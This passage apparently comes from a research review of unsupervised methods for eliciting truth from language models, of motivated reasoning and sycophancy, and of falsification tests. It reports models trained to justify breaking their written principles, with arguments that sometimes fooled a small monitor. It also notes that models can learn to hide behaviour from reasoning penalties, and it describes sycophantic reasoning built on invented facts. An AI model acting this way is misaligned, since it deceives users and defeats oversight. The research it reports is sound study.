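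In practice, peer training helped. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen models with Llama models and gave one model in each pair reworded questions. Average scores on seven tests of mathematics, coding and science were 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points higher than after majority-vote training. They were also slightly higher than after training on correct answers, although all the training questions were mathematical and most of the tests were not. By the end of a longer comparison, the paired models scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than models trained on their own votes.

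The benefit seems to come from the models making different mistakes. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the same wrong answer on 1.8 per cent of 500 problems, compared with 5.2 per cent for two sets of answers from Qwen2.5-7B alone. Across 12 training runs, the pairs that disagreed more at the end tended to outperform majority-vote training by more.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies that need only one model in training. The first has the model answer each question in its original form and in a reworded form, and uses the majority answer to each version to reward attempts at the other. The second rewards the model for matching the majority answer from a "teacher", a slowly changing average of the model's earlier versions. The table shows both methods' scores on MATH-500.

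| Training questions and model | Own votes | Reworded questions | Slow teacher | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base | 79.8% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| MATH, Qwen3-4B-Base | 77.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 78.6% |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.8% | 50.2% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B-Base | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 86.6% |
| DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B-Base | 73.4% | 73.8% | 77.8% | 83.6% |
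| DAPO-14k, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42.8% | 46.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% |

Rewording worked well on MATH, but training still collapsed on DAPO-14k. The researchers suspect this is because MATH questions can be reworded in more varied ways. Rewording also doesn't prevent the simplest shortcut, since a model that answers "0" to both versions of a question still earns the full reward.

The slow teacher stayed stable on every set of questions tested. If the model suddenly develops a bad habit, the habit takes time to reach the teacher's votes, so they do not immediately reward it. But the teacher must keep learning. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 80.6 per cent after training on DAPO-14k with the slow teacher, but 78.0 per cent with a teacher that never changed. Wilson and colleagues similarly found that votes from the untrained model delivered only 63 per cent of the correct update by step 20, compared with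 98 per cent for the current model's votes.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues look for extra evidence in the reasoning itself. They collect the answers from all the attempts at a question, then measure which one the model assigns the highest probability after each step of an attempt. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this was the attempt's own final answer after 82 per cent of the steps in correct attempts, but only 24 per cent in incorrect ones. Their training method, CoVo, rewards answers that become the most probable early in their attempts and stay that way, with a bonus for less predictable steps. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2 per cent on MATH-500 after this training, compared with 67.8 after majority-vote training and 67.4 after one standard method that uses correct answers.

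CoVo's reward stayed accurate for longer than majority voting's, but it is lower when an attempt favours an answer other than its final one until late in the reasoning. A model that starts with the wrong answer, then finds and corrects its mistake, can therefore receive a lower reward than one that commits to an answer immediately. Early commitment was associated with correctness in the attempts the researchers studied, but a model rewarded for it could learn to stop revising its answers.

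## Whether the most consistent answers are the true ones

A search for coherence finds the truth only if truth is the pattern that makes the answers fit together best, but other patterns can do this too. Someone sorting political claims into two piles could separate true from false, left-wing from right-wing, or what one newspaper would print from what it wouldn't. Each rule makes the labels easy to predict from one another, and without an answer key it is hard to tell which rule the search has found.

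### Looking for truth inside a model

An early method relied on consistency. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, instead of the answers it writes. They hoped that a model might represent whether a statement is true even when its output is false. The method has four steps:

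1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two opposite statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference between the two words themselves.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability that a statement is true.

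The training uses no correct answers. If the probe gives probability p to the "Yes" statement and q to the "No" statement, training minimises the average of

(p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term rewards consistency and is zero when p and q add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. The best possible score is zero, which a probe gets by answering 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. A probe that is wrong about every question therefore scores as well as one that is always right. Burns and colleagues checked both ways of reading each probe and reported the more accurate one.

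Across ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy on five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS stayed above 82 per cent.

Burns and colleagues argued that the method works because few features of a model besides truth are likely to be this consistent. Their own comparison with principal component analysis (PCA) casts doubt on that explanation. PCA finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most and ignores consistency. It averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy, so the consistency requirement added only about one percentage point.

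### Picking up a character's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features besides truth satisfy both terms. Any yes-or-no property of a question will do, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe can answer 1 and 0 when the number is even, and 0 and 1 when it is odd. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the probe gets a perfect score even though its answers have no connection to truth.

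The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. In many runs, CCS had instead learned to identify the added word perfectly.

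In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and that opinion was again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Her opinion was unusually prominent because the prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

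That explanation doesn't cover another experiment, in which Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed her classifying other texts by topic. She was always correct except when the topic was a company, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, while staying accurate on other topics. PCA was mostly accurate on companies and other topics alike.

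Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency requirements to have the same problem. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so adding more rules of logic may not distinguish that knowledge from those beliefs.

### Three harder tests

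Methods such as Wen and colleagues' ICM look for consistent labels that predict one another. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods of this kind still work on less convenient data. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most salient feature, the training examples were evenly split between true and false, and the model could answer every question.

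The experiments used pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. These open models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. They had to judge each claim without first writing out any reasoning.

Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping, a related method that takes less compute, instead of ICM itself. Bootstrapping labels some examples, puts those labels in the prompt, labels the examples again, and repeats. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's. Canavan and colleagues also tested CCS, PCA and probes trained on easy questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues had retrained the model on its labels, but none of these methods did.

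The first challenge was to judge one feature when another was more salient.

| Data | What the model had to judge | Competing feature |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Which of two solutions is correct | A professor's agreement, odd punctuation or a changed tense |
| LIAR, statements by politicians and others | Whether the statement is accurate | Whether it is left-wing or right-wing |
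| Civil Comments, comments on news sites | Whether the comment is sexually explicit | Whether it is toxic |

On GSM8K, Canavan and colleagues attached one competing feature at a time to a randomly chosen solution. Saying that a professor agreed with the solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was altered punctuation, and within 2 when it was a changed tense. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion did the most harm because it is the most salient of the three.

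The professor's opinion is also normally good evidence. Suppose a model thinks one solution is 70 per cent likely to be right, but a professor who is right nine times in ten prefers the other. The odds on the first solution fall from 7/3 to 7/27, a probability of about 21 per cent, so the model should change its answer. In this test, the professor was right only half the time, but the model could not have known that. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect sensible deference rather than a failure to look for the truth.

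The results on LIAR are harder to explain away, because a statement's political leaning was unrelated to its accuracy in that dataset. Even when the model was asked whether statements were factually correct, the labels from every method except ensembles, which combine many probes, matched political leaning better than accuracy. But an 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information to judge whether an obscure political claim is accurate, while the claim's leaning is often obvious from the wording, so a model with more knowledge might do better.

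On Civil Comments, the prompt was about sexual explicitness, but most methods' labels matched toxicity about as well or better. Only bootstrapping's labels matched sexual explicitness clearly better, although bootstrapping had failed on LIAR.

### Rare cases and questions of value

People would most like to use these methods to catch rare misconduct that they cannot easily spot, so most of the training examples would be innocent. This second challenge is a particular problem for CCS. If every claim in the training data is true, every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false. CCS subtracts each group's average, which then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

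On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did become much less accurate when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, both methods were at least as accurate as with balanced data, which the same argument would not predict.

The results were worse on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When at least 99 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them had more than a 75 per cent chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe trained only on easy questions reached 87 per cent with the larger model but 67 per cent with the smaller.

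For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted methods to be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the opinions, so they measured how much of the variation in all the scores came from the mathematics. The ideal is 100 per cent, and a method that treats both kinds of claim alike gets 50. Every method without access to the correct labels got less than 60 per cent. If the two kinds of claim have the same average score, the scores for political opinions were more than 80 per cent as spread out as those for mathematics.

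Some methods failed by learning to separate mathematics from politics. The blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that bootstrapping was good at telling correct mathematics from incorrect, but on the same 70-billion-parameter model it eventually marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Its confidence was similar in both subjects, even though it had sorted the political answers by ideology rather than truth.

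### Combining probes and adding easy questions

One possible remedy is to use many probes, in the hope that at least one responds to truth. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 at a time. In one version, they added the probes one by one and reversed any that disagreed with the existing group on more than half the examples. This also relies on agreement, so if most of the probes respond to political leaning, the group will too.

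Another version gives more weight to probes that do well on easy questions with known answers, and a further one trains a single probe on both the CCS score and the easy questions. Both bring in some outside information about truth, but a probe can get easy questions right for reasons that don't carry over to harder subjects.

Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political labels on LIAR but did not solve the problem on Civil Comments. No method did reliably well on all three challenges. An earlier paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), proposes removing distracting features by grouping similar activations and adjusting each group separately. Canavan and colleagues found that this did not appreciably improve results when they added the professor's opinion.

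### Plausible across many questions

These results count against the claim by Qiu and colleagues that being plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful. Their argument concerns a deceiver who must avoid any true statement that would expose the lie. That is difficult for someone inventing a false solution to a mathematics problem. It is much easier for someone repeating an ideology, because other people have already worked out what it implies about guns, taxes and schools. A model trained on enough text expressing an ideology or the views of a well-known public figure can infer the next answer from the previous ones, whether or not any of them are true.

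Political opinions are a limited test because they have no agreed factual answers. LIAR does have factual answers, and the labels there followed political leaning. A weaker version of the claim still stands, that it is hard to make unrelated errors plausible together.

Coherence may also explain less of ICM's earlier success than it seemed to. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) took data on which ICM had done well and put randomly labelled examples in the prompt. Random labels are not coherent and contain no information about truth, but they show the model what kind of answer to give. These labels produced between 53 and 93 per cent of the improvement that correct labels brought. If a model scored 60 per cent with no examples and 80 per cent with correctly labelled ones, random labels would bring it to between 71 and 79 per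 cent. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such simple techniques may fail where people's mistaken beliefs are consistent and salient.

### Whether stronger models would expose the conflicts

The best reply is that a false belief system looks coherent only if the model hasn't examined it closely. Qiu and colleagues argue that stronger models, reasoning for longer, will find conflicts that are not obvious from the training text. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an ideology answers 100 related questions by a simple rule, which makes each answer 0.1 bits more predictable than the true one and gives the ideology a 10-bit lead. If each conflict the model finds with known facts cuts that lead by 2 bits, the ideology still leads by 4 bits after three conflicts, but the truth leads by 2 bits after six.

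Some evidence suggests that larger models help. Wen and colleagues found that, on common misconceptions, ICM did moderately worse than training on correct answers with an 8-billion-parameter model, but about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model also did much better at spotting malicious commands after training on easy questions, though that method relies on known answers.

There is less evidence about reasoning. When Qiu and colleagues compared scoring models, size helped pretrained models more than it helped models trained to reason. But the models only assigned probabilities to existing text, so the result is weak evidence of what they would have found by reasoning at length.

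A stronger model may also be better at predicting what people with false beliefs will say. The prompts in these experiments typically end with "I think this claim is", and a pretrained model completes the sentence by predicting what some writer thought. If the earlier labels suggest that the writer is a committed believer, the model can predict that they will explain away a contrary fact. Even if the model notices the conflict, the believer's answers are still as predictable, so the ideology scores no worse for consistency. Longer reasoning would help only if it led the model to judge the claim itself instead of predicting the writer's opinion.

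No later work seems to have overcome all three challenges, and Canavan and colleagues did not let their models reason before answering. A direct test would repeat the LIAR experiment with a much stronger model and give it more and more time to reason. If the reply is right, the labels should gradually shift from following political leaning to following accuracy.

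## How far this resembles motivated reasoning in people

A model that predicts what a committed believer would write will also reproduce how the believer explains away contrary facts. But a model might explain facts away even when it isn't imitating anyone, and people explain them away for at least two different reasons.

People sometimes want to reach a particular conclusion. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) takes its definition of motivated reasoning from a 1990 article by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Under this definition, a motivated reasoner works towards a desired outcome, for example by emphasising the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it.

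People can also settle on the story that fits best without wanting it to be true. A detective with a grudge against a suspect may look for faults in his alibi and dismiss it because she wants him convicted. A detective who has never heard of him may find the same faults and dismiss it too, because the motive and eyewitness accounts already point to him. The first detective would read the alibi differently if she had no grudge, but the second would do so only if the other evidence were weaker.

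### A program that rejects observations

Paul Thagard's 1989 computer program ECHO shows how a system with no wishes can come to reject an observation. As described in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997), the program gives each claim or observation a unit, whose activation runs from −1 for complete rejection to 1 for complete acceptance. A positive link joins a hypothesis to an observation it explains, and a negative link joins claims that contradict each other or compete to explain the same thing. Every observation also has a positive link to a special unit whose activation is always 1. This link favours acceptance of observations, because they have usually proved right.

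The other units typically start at 0, and the program updates them all repeatedly. A unit's net input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link between them. If the net input is positive, the unit's new activation is

0.95 × old activation + net input × (1 − old activation)

and otherwise it is

0.95 × old activation + net input × (1 + old activation)

Multiplying by 0.95 makes a unit's activation fade unless its neighbours sustain it. Thagard's standard weights are 0.04 for positive links and −0.06 for negative ones.

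With these weights, an observation that has no other links settles at 0.04/(0.05 + 0.04), or 0.44. Suppose instead that the observation is Dunnit's alibi, which conflicts with two claims: that he committed the murder, and that he was in town that night. If other evidence holds both claims at 0.7, the alibi's net input is

0.04 − (0.06 × 0.7) − (0.06 × 0.7) = −0.044

and its activation settles at −0.47. The alibi ends up rejected despite its head start.

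Links in ECHO work in both directions, so a conclusion can lower the activation of the evidence against it. Some influence of this kind is reasonable, as when physicists suspected a fault in the experiment that seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. But in ECHO the rejected alibi also becomes, in effect, evidence of guilt. Its negative activation is multiplied by a negative weight, so the product is positive and adds 0.028 to the net input of each claim the alibi contradicts, as much as a supporting observation with an activation of 0.7 would add.

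### How students judged a libel case

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, looked for the same two-way influence in people. They asked students to judge a fictional case in which a software company, Quest, sues an investor called Smith for libel. Smith had posted a warning about Quest online, and the company then went bankrupt. The two sides disagree on six points, including whether the warning was true, whether it caused the bankruptcy, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

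Before reading the case, the students rated similar statements about unrelated companies and people on a scale from −5 to 5. They rated the arguments again after giving a verdict. The table shows their average agreement with Quest's side. The figures for the third experiment exclude the question of Smith's motive because the researchers gave the two groups different information about it.

| Experiment | Group | Before the case | After the verdict |
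|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| 1 | Decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| 2 | Decided for Quest | −0.34 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Decided for Smith | −0.30 | −1.03 |
| 3 | Read that Smith was unscrupulous | −0.27 | 0.93 |
| 3 | Read that Smith was honest | 0.01 | −0.71 |

In the first experiment, 26 students decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, but three quarters of all the students rated their confidence at one of the two highest levels. Their opinions also became much more coherent. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, only 2 were significantly positive before the students read the case, and 20 were afterwards. The two groups had read the same arguments and moved in opposite directions, so the arguments alone can't explain the change.

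The students could have been defending a verdict they had already given. To check, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of them to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and meanwhile to state a preliminary leaning and rate the arguments. Nearly all of the shift in ratings had happened by this point, before they gave a verdict. Stating a leaning is a mild commitment, but it was not always a firm decision, since six of the 30 later changed their minds. The main figures exclude these six.

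In the third experiment, 64 students judged the Quest case. Half read that Smith had a history of honest concern for the companies he invested in, and half read that he had a history of unscrupulous manipulation. Quest won 28 per cent of the verdicts in the first group and 78 per cent in the second. The information about Smith's character is relevant to his motive, but it also changed the students' views on whether his message had caused the bankruptcy. Their views on free speech and on the newspaper comparison moved in the same direction, though neither change was statistically significant by itself.

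An unscrupulous person is less believable in general, which might explain some of these effects. But Holyoak and Simon tested three statistical models based on that idea, and all three fitted the results less well than a model in which the influence spread through the verdict.

Students also misremembered their earlier opinions. In the third experiment, those who decided for Smith had originally given ratings that averaged −0.34, but they recalled ratings that averaged −0.81. Someone who remembers always having thought the evidence was weak has little reason to suspect that reaching a verdict changed their view of it.

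A simulation using a variant of ECHO reproduced the general pattern. A slight initial dislike of internet regulation grew into strong acceptance of a verdict for Smith and of all his arguments. Holyoak and Simon chose the links themselves, so the simulation shows only that the mechanism could produce the shifts.

Nobody gave the students a stake in the outcome, although some may have sympathised with one side. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports similar shifts among people with different attitudes in later experiments with a complex legal case. When participants changed their preferred decision, their view of the facts changed to match.

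A person can also favour a belief both because they want it to be true and because it fits their other beliefs. Anna Salamon suggests in *"Flinching away from truth" is often about protecting the epistemology* that people often avoid a truth to protect the way they form their beliefs. For example, a detective might think that one wrongful arrest would prove she can't judge evidence at all. She then has a reason to avoid Dunnit's alibi, even if she doesn't care what happens to the suspect. Showing her that a good detective can make a wrongful arrest might help her more than further argument about the alibi.

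### What strong prior answers do to a model's reasoning

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's initial answer shapes the reasoning that is supposed to produce its final one. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and gave them multiple-choice questions. To measure prior belief, they recorded the probability a model gave to each option when it answered without reasoning. They measured the strength of the belief by its entropy, which for n options is

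−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option is equally likely. With five options, a model that gives 90 per cent to one and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.29, so its belief is fairly strong.

The main analysis covered Mistral-7B's answers to common-sense questions. When its prior belief was strong, the model wrote shorter reasoning, with more support for its answer and fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives. The reasoning was also more likely to end at the original answer, even when that answer was wrong. Overall, writing out its reasoning lowered Mistral's accuracy on these questions from 71 to 69 per cent, but raised its accuracy on algebra problems from 22 to 34 per cent.

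Short, one-sided reasoning is not always a fault. Easy questions need little argument, and models tend to be surer about them. Wan and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which one model read reasoning written by another. They chose cases where the reasoning contained enough information to answer the question but contradicted the reading model's initial answer. The table shows how often the reading model adopted the answer that the reasoning supported.

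| Questions | Model reading the reasoning | Strong prior belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Common sense | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |

Bayes's rule would also make a confident reasoner harder to persuade. With two options, a model that is 95 per cent sure should switch only if the new argument has a likelihood ratio of more than 19 to 1 against its answer. Wan and colleagues did not measure how strong the arguments were, so the table can't show whether the models resisted too much. The study also covered only a single pass of reasoning, whereas newer models often change direction partway through.

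In these results, the models behaved more like ECHO than like Kunda's motivated reasoner. The favoured answer had an initial advantage, but nothing in the experiment gave the models a motive for reaching it.

### Training a model towards a conclusion

Reinforcement learning comes closer to supplying a motive, because it makes some conclusions more probable regardless of the arguments for them. Howe and Carroll trained five copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, rewarding one for complying with harmful requests and the others for always recommending the riskier option, the safer one, the immediate payoff or the delayed one. They then gave each model a "constitution", a set of written principles that required the opposite behaviour.

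As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and wrote more justifications for breaking it. One model, whose principles favoured long-term benefit, recommended an immediate payoff. It misread a principle about helpfulness and played down the larger, later reward by saying "I may not even need it in a year". Another argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society because it would anger people and lead them to fight racism. These justifications sometimes led a small monitoring model to approve answers it had rejected when shown the answers alone, but they rarely misled a more capable monitor.

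Another AI model judged how motivated the reasoning was, scoring it from 1 to 5. One of the researchers scored 50 examples independently and came within a point of the judge's score on 46. But the scores rose almost exactly as obedience to the constitution fell, so the judge may partly have been scoring disobedience rather than the quality of the argument. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, on one small model. In four of the five settings, they asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles, which invites it to justify that answer afterwards. When they removed that step, obedience still declined in most settings, though less than before.

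Even this behaviour may not require a desire for a particular outcome. The model received no reward while answering the test questions. Training had left it with a strong tendency towards one answer, but the prompt contained principles against that answer. The model reinterpreted the principles so that they appeared consistent with its answer. Models trained towards opposite choices did this equally readily, so the pattern did not depend on any particular outcome being attractive.

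### When the user has an opinion

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, can give a model a conclusion before it starts to reason. A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model may rightly become less sure of its answer when the user disagrees. But if the user doesn't explain why, the considerations on each side stay the same, and the disagreement is no reason to leave any out.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examined the reasoning behind sycophantic answers. On questions with a correct answer, the models most often gave reasoning that supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded in favour of the suggested one. Less often, they made calculation errors or invented facts that supported it. On questions of opinion, they sometimes listed points for the favoured option and ignored the other.

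Such omissions are hard to notice because every point that remains may be accurate. They can also affect the user's decision. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the AI gave people disproportionately many considerations supporting their own position. The study found no evidence that people compensated by giving more weight to the opposing ones they heard, though this result is only correlational.

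Sycophancy can be hard to separate from reasonable deference. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) sets out criteria for telling them apart in models that reason about images. It counts reasoning as sycophantic if the model treats the user's wrong belief as a reason to change its reading of the image, instead of a hypothesis to check against the image. It also counts reasoning as sycophantic if the model reaches the correct answer and then reverses it without citing anything new in the image, but not if the model merely sounds less certain.

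### Whether written reasoning shows what moved the answer

In all these studies, the written reasoning may also not reflect what determined the model's answer. Howe and Carroll distinguish this problem from motivated reasoning. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, even if that process was biased. A model could also write a careful, balanced argument that had no effect on its choice.

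Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, a label marking one option as correct, or an earlier answer that the prompt falsely presented as the model's own. If a model switched to the suggested option, they classed its reasoning as motivated. The false earlier answer changed the most responses, and the label changed the fewest. Hints changed answers least often on algebra and more often on common-sense questions, where it is easier to argue for any option.

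The researchers then used a keyword filter to remove cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint, and trained probes to recognise motivated reasoning from the models' activations. Probes given only the activations from before the model wrote any reasoning ranked a random motivated case above a random unmotivated one 65 to 82 per cent of the time. When the task was to tell motivated answers from those the model would have given anyway, these early probes did about as well as another AI model that read the complete reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better.

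In one example, a probe identified the option suggested by a hint with 99 per cent accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Midway through, accuracy fell close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, then rose to 95 per cent near the end, although the written text never mentioned the hint. This is suggestive, but Mirtaheri and Belkin have not established which features the probes use or whether those features cause the answer. A model is probably easier to sway when it is unsure, so the early probes may partly be detecting uncertainty.

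Researchers disagree about how much a model's written reasoning steps matter. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had little effect on answers to mathematics questions. In an experiment by Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, replacing correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, whose model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, says such models reason "like a human would". He attributes some earlier criticism of their abilities to a training quirk in now-obsolete models.

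Success on a hard problem shows that the process works, but not that the written reasoning describes everything that influenced it. Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. Howe and Carroll point to a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide unwanted behaviour instead of giving it up.

### Bias without a demonstrated wish

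Models most resemble people in letting a conclusion influence how they assess considerations that they should judge independently of it. The students Holyoak and Simon studied changed their view of an argument to suit a verdict they were still forming. Language models can similarly give fewer reasons against an answer they already favour, or reinterpret instructions that rule it out.

Nobody has shown that models have the wish or discomfort that can drive motivated reasoning in people, though some descriptions assume they do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, defines one form of sycophancy as leaving out relevant concerns because raising them "would be uncomfortable". An observer can see that a concern is missing, but would need other evidence to attribute the omission to discomfort, or even to a tendency to avoid uncomfortable subjects. A better test, which none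 of these experiments ran, would keep the evidence and the model's initial answer the same and change what the model stood to gain from each conclusion, to see whether its reasoning changed.

The right remedy for sycophancy depends on its cause. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure to ignore information about who holds a view. The researchers took 60 everyday disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner, and compared a model's support for a position when the user called it "my" opinion and when the user called it "their" opinion. They also let two models consult a copy of themselves that had not seen whose opinion was whose. Both mostly left the final decision to the copy. A person determined to side with the user would have had a reason to overrule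 the copy, so this result fits a bias caused by knowing who holds the view better than it fits a wish to agree with the user. However, a model might also defer to the copy simply because it tends to defer.

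## Whether models change their minds when evidence goes against them

Most studies of bias in the chain of thought give the model its evidence. A model that has to find its own can also protect a belief while gathering evidence, by never running a test that might count against it.

### Looking for a counterexample

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason studied how people test their own guesses. He told 29 participants that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each proposal, they learned only whether the set followed the rule, which was that the numbers had to be in increasing order. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will get a yes. If she only tries sets that fit her guess, she will keep getting a yes and never find out that the guess is too narrow. Trying 1, 2, 10 would show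 her the mistake, because that set follows the rule but doesn't go up by two.

Only six participants announced the correct rule on their first try. On average, those six had proposed 1.79 sets that conflicted with their current guess for every set that fitted it. For participants whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this task to eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran with and without a "thinking" mode that adds a chain of thought. Each game began with three numbers that fitted four possible rules. On each of up to 45 turns, the model stated a guess, proposed three new numbers and learned whether they followed the hidden rule. To calculate Wason's ratio, the researchers had another model translate each guess into a short program, then used the program to check whether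 the next proposal fitted that guess.

Without extra help, success rates ranged from 6 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model proposed more sets that fitted its guess than sets that conflicted with it, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

The researchers also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In the first, they told the model to pick a property of its last proposal and try numbers with the opposite property. In the second, they asked it for two opposite rules, so that every set of numbers fit one or the other and no result counted as a failure. In thinking mode, average success rose from 42 per cent to 56 per cent with these prompts, and Gemini reached 78 per cent. Models without thinking mode improved little with the first prompt and, on average, did worse with the second.

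The ratio does not explain all the differences in success. Thinking mode helped all three Qwen3 models find more rules, even though it made them less likely to look for counterexamples.

| Model | Success without thinking | Ratio | Success with thinking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |

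The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test someone expects to succeed can still refute their guess. For example, one rule set in *Failing to Falsify* includes "all positive" and "all prime". If a model guesses "all positive" when the hidden rule is "all prime", then 4, 6, 8 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because most of their hidden rules are broad, and a guess that is narrower than the hidden rule can be refuted only by a set of numbers that conflicts with the guess. Where guesses are too broad, a low ratio would not be a sign of bias.

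Training can change the habit. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tests the model had proposed when prompted to think in opposites, then gave it problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. If its first answer to a problem was wrong, it had up to five more attempts. The retrained model eventually solved 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 33 per cent for the original. A larger model improved only from 73 to 80 per cent, which could have been due to chance.

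### Evidence that should reverse an answer

A model may also receive contrary evidence and fail to act on it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this with a program that generates problems whose conclusions later information can overturn. The program builds a network of objects and properties, connected by rules such as "Red objects are generally cubic". It gives the objects invented names, such as "Kitylu", so a model cannot answer from memory.

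The model receives the facts one at a time. If it is told that the Kitylu is red, it should conclude that the Kitylu is cubic. If it is then told that the Kitylu is an exception to the rule, it should withdraw that conclusion. After each new fact, an algorithm traces the paths through the network and determines whether the answer is yes, no or unknown. Specific information overrides general information, and the answer is unknown if two conflicting paths are equally specific. Every turn therefore has a known right answer, which measures such as the Martingale Score don't require.

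The researchers measured failure to revise on turns where a model had just answered yes. They took its accuracy when the next fact supported that answer and subtracted its accuracy when the next fact counted against it. The table shows this gap in percentage points for two kinds of problem. One uses chains of general rules, sometimes with sources of differing reliability. In the other, categories pass their properties down to subcategories unless something blocks them.

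| Model | Chains of rules | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
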